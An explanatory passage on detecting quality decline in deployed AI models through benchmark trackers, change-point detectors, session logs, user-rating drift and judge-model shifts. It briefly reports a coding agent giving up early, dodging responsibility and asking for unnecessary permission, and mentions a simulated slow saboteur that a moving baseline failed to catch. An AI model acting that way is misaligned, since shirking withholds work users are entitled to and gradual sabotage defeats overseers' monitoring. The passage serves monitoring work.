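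Suppose the agent always passes 20 tasks, always fails 12, and passes the other 18 half the time. The average is still 58%, but only the 18 uncertain tasks add noise. The standard error drops from 7 points to 4.2, and a three-point fall takes about 12 days to detect instead of 34.

This calculation leaves out anything that affects all the tasks on the same day, such as a busy server. A tracker can check for such effects by comparing the actual spread of its daily scores with the spread the formula predicts. If the actual spread is larger, something other than chance in individual tasks is affecting the scores.

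### Weighting the tasks

A tracker can also give some tasks more weight than others, using the same formula as climate scientists. Suppose the agent passes 25 easy tasks 98% of the time and 25 hard ones 50% of the time, and a fault lowers every pass rate by five points. The results are independent, so the best weight for each task is its expected shift divided by its variance:

- easy task: 0.05 / (0.98 × 0.02) = 2.55
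- hard task: 0.05 / (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.20

An easy task gets almost 13 times the weight of a hard one because failures on easy tasks are so rare that a few extra stand out. These weights raise the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one day's data from 0.93 with equal weights to 3.44, so the tracker needs 3.7 times less data.

The normal approximation exaggerates this gain. At baseline, the agent fails an easy task only once every two days, and counts that small don't follow a bell curve. The fault also more than triples the variance of each easy task's result. An exact calculation using only the easy tasks gives a detection time of four days, with an alarm at the fifth failure in 100 attempts. Weighting all tasks equally takes about seven days, so the gain is closer to twofold.

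The gain also depends on the fault. The next table uses the normal approximation for three faults that each lower the overall pass rate by five points.

| Fault | Equal weights | Weights of 2.55 and 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task falls by 5 points | 7 days | 2 days |
| Only easy tasks fall, by 10 points | 7 days | 1 day |
| Only hard tasks fall, by 10 points | 7 days | 85 days |

An equal fall on every task is plausible if the fault is random, such as a server occasionally corrupting an answer. A general loss of ability would probably affect some tasks more than others. If it lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task, a hard task might fall from 50% to 45% while an easy one falls only from 98% to 97.6%. The expected shift is then roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is also the variance, so every task should get the same weight, and the plain pass rate is the optimal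 fingerprint for this kind of fault.

### A tracker with Page–Hinkley detectors

A second public tracker accumulates evidence from day to day. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes separate tests of coding, reasoning and tool use for 25 models. The coding test runs every four hours and the others once a day. For each model and test, a *Page–Hinkley detector* works as follows:

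1. Take the median of the day's scores and subtract it from the average of all the days so far.
2. Subtract a tolerance of 0.01, and add the result to a running total.
3. Raise an alarm when the total is far enough above its lowest point so far. The threshold is 0.30 for coding and reasoning. For tool use it is 0.50, and the total has to stay above it for three daily runs.

Measuring from the lowest point has the same effect as the reset in Page's CUSUM. The main difference is that this detector estimates its baseline as it runs. It cannot raise an alarm until it has ten days of data, and it starts again whenever the operators change the test.

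A baseline that includes the latest days gradually moves toward the faulty level. The size of the constants suggests that scores run from 0 to 1, which would make the tolerance one percentage point and the threshold 30. Ignoring noise, the detector would then take eight days to detect a five-point fall if it had 100 days of history, and 16 days if it had only ten. A three-point fall would take 18 days to detect with 100 days of history. With ten days of history, the detector would never detect it, because the total would peak at about 12 points and then shrink once the average had moved most of the way to the new level.

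A separate hourly check looks for sudden collapses. It makes two attempts at each of two fixed tasks and compares scores from the last 6 and 24 hours with those from the previous week. It raises an alarm only if the score falls by at least 12 points and the p-value is below 0.01. When the operators inserted 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50 into past data, the check caught them all, with a median delay of four hours. This result doesn't show how well the check detects more moderate falls.

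On 8 November 2026, all 75 of AI Stupid Level's Page–Hinkley detectors were active and none had raised an alarm. This is good evidence against large, lasting declines in the models they monitor, but weak evidence against falls of a few points. Past alarms also need some caution, because the site has recorded more than 1,600 change points and incidents and has retracted 492 incidents, which stay in its data marked as retracted. Each score is labelled with the version of the test that produced it, so users can avoid comparing results from different versions.

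### Evidence from session logs

Both trackers mostly score whether the agent succeeds. On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, published the analysis that InfoQ later mentioned, which examined how the agent worked in 6,852 Claude Code sessions. VentureBeat reports that it covered 234,760 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command, and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. Laurenzo concluded that Claude had reasoned much less deeply since February and could no longer be trusted with complex engineering.

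Claw Times reports that the average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. A script also checked for what Laurenzo called stop-hook violations, which TechRadar describes as giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. The script found none before 8 March and about ten a day for the rest of the month.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, disputed the conclusion about reasoning. Anthropic began hiding the model's reasoning from the interface in February, and Cherny said this did not affect the reasoning itself. An estimate of reasoning depth based on visible reasoning could therefore fall even if the model reasoned as much as before. But Cherny said two other changes did affect reasoning. From 9 February the model determined how long to think, and in early March the default effort went down.

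The objection doesn't apply to the other two figures, since counting file reads doesn't require seeing the reasoning. The violations also began within days of the cut in effort, which Anthropic later confirmed as one cause of the complaints. But the logs came from one team with no comparison group, and its projects may have changed over those months. The count of zero violations before 8 March is informative only if the script was already running. Claude Opus 4.6 itself wrote the analysis, so an independent recount would have been worthwhile.

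Measures like these can reveal a change much sooner than a pass rate, since a rise from zero to ten violations a day is noticeable without a month of data. But they are weaker evidence of harm than a falling pass rate, because an agent that reads fewer files may simply have become more efficient. Real sessions also include situations that short benchmark tasks leave out, such as the idle hour that triggered Anthropic's caching bug.

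### Broken tasks

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and it has withdrawn its earlier advice to use the benchmark. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, in which an automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious ones. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Experienced engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%.

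In one task, the instructions showed a line of text beginning with one space, but the hidden tests required two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. Other tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions, or tests so loose that an incomplete solution could pass.

These faults matter less for detecting change than for measuring ability, because a constant error cancels when a tracker compares a model with its own past. A task that the agent can never pass adds no noise, but it wastes a run. If 15 of 50 tasks are impossible, the tracker needs 43% more days than with 50 working ones. Loose tests can hide a decline by accepting worse solutions. Overly strict tests could make a harmless change in how a model formats its code look like a loss of ability.

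Some of the broken tasks can be solved, since the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By September 2026, one collection of developers' own results listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%, according to the software company Morph. Small declines are harder to detect at such high scores. A loss of ability that lowers a pass rate of 58% by three points would lower one of 90% by only about 1.2 points. The daily noise is also smaller at 90%, but by the simple formula, detecting the decline with 50 tasks a day would still take about 84 days instead of 34.

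### New versions and new baselines

Marginlab always tests the newest version of Claude Code with the best available model. It therefore moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 after the new model came out in February 2026. This keeps the results relevant to users, but each new model needs a new baseline. By the simple formula, tests with a baseline of less than 34 days can never reliably detect a three-point fall, however long they continue afterwards.

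Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's newest Opus model for about ten weeks. Even if a fault had begun halfway through, leaving five weeks of data on either side, the tracker could have reliably detected only a drop of at least 4.2 points.

The brevity instruction was harder to detect because Anthropic released it on the same day as Opus 4.7. A tracker that switched models that day would have had no results for Opus 4.7 without the instruction. It could have detected the effect by also continuing to test Opus 4.6, or by running Opus 4.7 in both the old and new versions of Claude Code.

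Scores are also not directly comparable if the tasks change between tests. On 12 April 2026, the operators of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. The software researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first test had used six tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks common to both, VentureBeat reports, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that change came from a single answer that nobody had repeated.

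## When the baseline moves: user ratings of unchanged models

Like BridgeBench's two scores, user ratings from different dates may not be comparable, even when the model and questions stay the same, because the users can change. If they gradually become harder to please, their ratings violate the assumption of stationarity behind most of the methods described so far. Users were among the first to notice the real declines at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company can't simply dismiss their complaints.

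Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured this effect in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one, a tie, or both being bad.

### The same pairs over 15 months

The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site depends on which models it offers at the time. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each pair of models only with itself. They used pairs in which both models were supposed to be fixed, either because the developer sells a dated version that it promises not to change or because it has published the model's weights. This gave them 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of 106 models, from May 2023 to August 2024. They then fitted the equation

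probability of "both are bad" = the pair's own level + β × months since May 2023

The first term absorbs how good the two models are, so β reflects only changes in the votes on the same pair.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). It rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The long-run rise may be somewhat slower than 1.71 points a month, because 92% of the votes date from 2024 and many pairs were on the site for only a few months. Among pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the share rose by 1.10 points a month.

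A change in who votes can't explain all of this, because the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month even when returning voters were compared with themselves. Newcomers also became harsher. For each month later that a person arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". Later newcomers may have got used to better models elsewhere, or they may have differed from earlier ones in other ways. The site identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" can be several people.

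Across the whole site, the share hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Over that period the models improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. The better models and the harsher votes almost cancelled out, so a chart of the overall share alone would have shown neither change.

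Voters' choices between two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. One would expect this if voters reject both answers whenever the better one falls below some minimum standard, since raising the standard produces more rejections but need not change which answer a voter prefers. In 2023, when votes were sparse, the stronger model's share fell, at one stage by 9 points.

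### Whether the models and the prompts stayed the same

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways to test other explanations. The table gives the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes for some of these checks.

| Votes included, or adjustment made | Rise per month (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty labels | 1.63 |
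| Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| Both models are dated OpenAI or Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Both models have a stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Only changes between major updates to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Only changes between any updates to the voting page | 1.03 |

The rise also appeared in each of the seven most common languages. Its size varied by more than a factor of two.

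The checks can't prove that the models were unchanged, because a server can run the same weights with different hidden instructions or settings. Chen and colleagues looked for such changes by tracking answer length, which was stable in only eight of the 40 models. The answers of Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public, grew by 5.9% a month, even after adjusting for the opponent, the language and the length of the prompt. Pairs of stable models received only 3% of the votes, and a stable length doesn't guarantee stable quality. Still, the rise affected models from many developers, and it's unlikely that all their servers got worse at the same time.

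Harder prompts are a more plausible rival explanation, because they would affect every model at once. The data include labels for each prompt but not its text, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical questions. The recorded features of the prompts and conversations explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, so adjusting for them could leave many other differences unaccounted for.

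On 7 August 2024, traffic on the site surged, and the share of "both are bad" votes on fixed pairs jumped by almost 9 points. This jump, at least, was probably not a gradual change in standards. Leaving out that week, the last in the data, lowers the monthly rise to 1.56 points. The models' average quality also rose almost linearly over time, so the study can't show that better models caused the harsher votes.

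For someone monitoring a model, harsher users and harder questions cause the same problem, since either can make an unchanged system look worse.

### How soon a fixed baseline fails

Suppose a company charts the share of answers that users reject. At baseline this is 17.1%, and with 1,400 independent ratings a day its standard deviation is one percentage point. The model never changes, but rejections rise by 1.71 points a month, or 0.057 points a day. The company uses the CUSUM from the refusal example, with an allowance of 0.5, a threshold of 4.4 and a nominal average run length of 500 days. If we ignore the noise:

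1. The total stays at zero until the rise exceeds the allowance, which takes 0.5 / 0.057 ≈ 9 days.
2. After another t days the total is about 0.057t² / 2, which reaches 4.4 when t ≈ 12.

The chart therefore signals a decline after about three weeks. With a rise of 1.10 points a month, it would take about four weeks.

Doubling the threshold would raise the nominal average run length to more than a century but delay this false alarm by only five days. Collecting more ratings would bring the alarm sooner, because it reduces the noise but not the drift. With four times as many ratings, the alarm would come after 13 days.

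People who visit a site to compare models may raise their standards faster than ordinary customers do, so the dates are only illustrative. But any steady drift will eventually trigger an alarm on a chart with a fixed baseline.

### Judging an unchanged model alongside

The company can have users rate an unchanged reference model over the same period, without telling them which model they are rating, and chart the difference between its rejection rate and the deployed model's. If users become stricter or ask harder questions, both rates rise and the effect largely cancels in the difference, as traffic noise did in the example with two metrics.

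Chen and colleagues tested this idea on 18 fixed models. Without a correction, "both are bad" votes on pairs that included the model rose significantly for 17 of the 18, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. They then estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include the model and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month, but three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

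The rise also differed by type of reference model, at 2.12 points a month for pairs of models with published weights and 1.41 for pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic versions. These figures come from partly different periods, but they suggest that a company shouldn't assume every reference drifts at the same rate as its product.

Running a reference model takes ratings away from the product and gives some users answers from an older model. If the company sends the reference a tenth of the 1,400 rated requests and the two models have similar rejection rates, the daily difference between those rates has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 1 point for the product's rate alone. Detecting a given shift then takes about 11 times as many days. Averaging the reference's rate over the past 28 days reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.2 points. This works because users'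 standards change slowly, but the average no longer cancels disturbances that affect both models on the same day.

The reference may also disappear. OpenAI withdraws older models from its API after giving notice. A company can avoid this by running a model with published weights on its own servers and keeping the settings fixed. When it has to replace a reference, it can run the old and new ones together for a while to measure the difference.

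Another option is to show users answers from two models and ask which is better. The Arena votes suggest that such choices are steadier than judgements of whether an answer is acceptable. But these comparisons would miss a fault that harms both models equally, such as a failing search tool that both rely on. Chen and colleagues suggest asking for both a choice and a separate judgement of acceptability each time. They also suggest having people rate saved answers to fixed prompts, to distinguish harsher standards from harder questions.

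### Updating the baseline

The easiest remedy is to re-estimate the baseline from recent data. In factory quality control, the baseline average usually comes from a target or a preliminary period, whereas some drift-detection software adds every new observation to a running average, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025).

Public health agencies use moving baselines because illness varies with the season. In *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) studied the method behind BioSense, a US system that tracks daily counts of symptoms at clinics and hospitals. The method compares each day's count with the average of seven recent days, leaving out the two days immediately before so that the start of an outbreak doesn't raise the baseline. The researchers added artificial one-day increases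 to real records from military clinics. At the same alert rate, lengthening the baseline from 7 to 28 days raised the share of these increases detected from 52% to 62% in one comparison, because the estimate of the noise became more stable.

A short gap between the baseline and the current day keeps an outbreak that grows within days out of the baseline, but not a slow decline. If a metric changes by r a day and the baseline data are on average L days old, the chart shows a departure of r × L, however long the change continues. For a 28-day baseline with a two-day gap, L is 16.5 days.

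The next table lists the departure in the rejection rate that each chart would show after a year, ignoring noise. The model's real decline raises the rejection rate by 0.5 points a month. The last row assumes a perfect reference.

| Chart | Only users' standards rise | Only the model declines | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 20.5 | 6.0 | 26.5 |
| 28-day moving baseline | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
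| Difference from an unchanged reference | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The moving baseline removes nearly all of the false decline, but it removes the same proportion of the real one. After a year, the model's decline has made six more answers in every hundred unacceptable, but the chart shows a departure of only 0.3 points, well within the daily noise. The slow saboteur in Helm and colleagues' simulation escaped detection for the same reason. Even a chart with a real reference would need some allowance for drift, because the 0.19 points a month that remained in the Arena test would add up to 2.3 points over a year.

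*Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes a system with a 50-day baseline and a ten-day gap. The system also filters out suspected outbreaks before they enter the baseline, but the filter relies on the detection limit, so it would remove little of a decline too slow to cross that limit.

Climate agencies keep two baselines for different purposes. Every decade, they update the 30-year averages that farmers and energy companies use for planning, most recently to 1991–2020. But the World Meteorological Organization still recommends 1961–1990 as a fixed period for tracking climate change (WMO, *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate*, 2021). An AI company could likewise use a moving baseline to detect sudden faults, and detect slow decline by comparing the model with a fixed reference every month or quarter.

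### Judges that are themselves models

Replacing human raters with an AI judge removes the gradual drift in people's standards, but scores can jump when the developer updates the judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score for the same essays by 133 points. Of the five version changes in the study, three made the judge harsher and two made it more lenient, so an operator can't assume that a newer judge will be stricter.

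Re-scoring a fixed set of essays reveals most of these jumps. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays. On average, calibrating each version against 100 essays with human scores removed the false 133-point decline, though a single calibration would typically still be off by about 7 points.

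A simple correction can't fix every change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as the judge of a set of proposals, the new judge gave 93% of them the same score. Subtracting a constant from the scores can't restore the lost differences between those proposals.

An operator can avoid such jumps by keeping the old version of the judge, but only while the provider offers it. Sunkavalli lost access to one judge partway through the study. Li used a fixed set of human-rated answers to separate changes in the judge from changes in the product, but this also has a running cost. The whole system, in which a stronger judge scored a sample of the traffic and regularly re-scored the fixed set, cost about 64% as much as having that judge score everything.

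Human ratings also become outdated. A judge calibrated on human ratings from 2023 will keep applying the standards of 2023. This helps show whether the model has changed, but it is weak evidence of whether today's users are satisfied. If their needs have grown, an unchanged model serves them less well, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both a measure with a fixed standard and one with the current standard.
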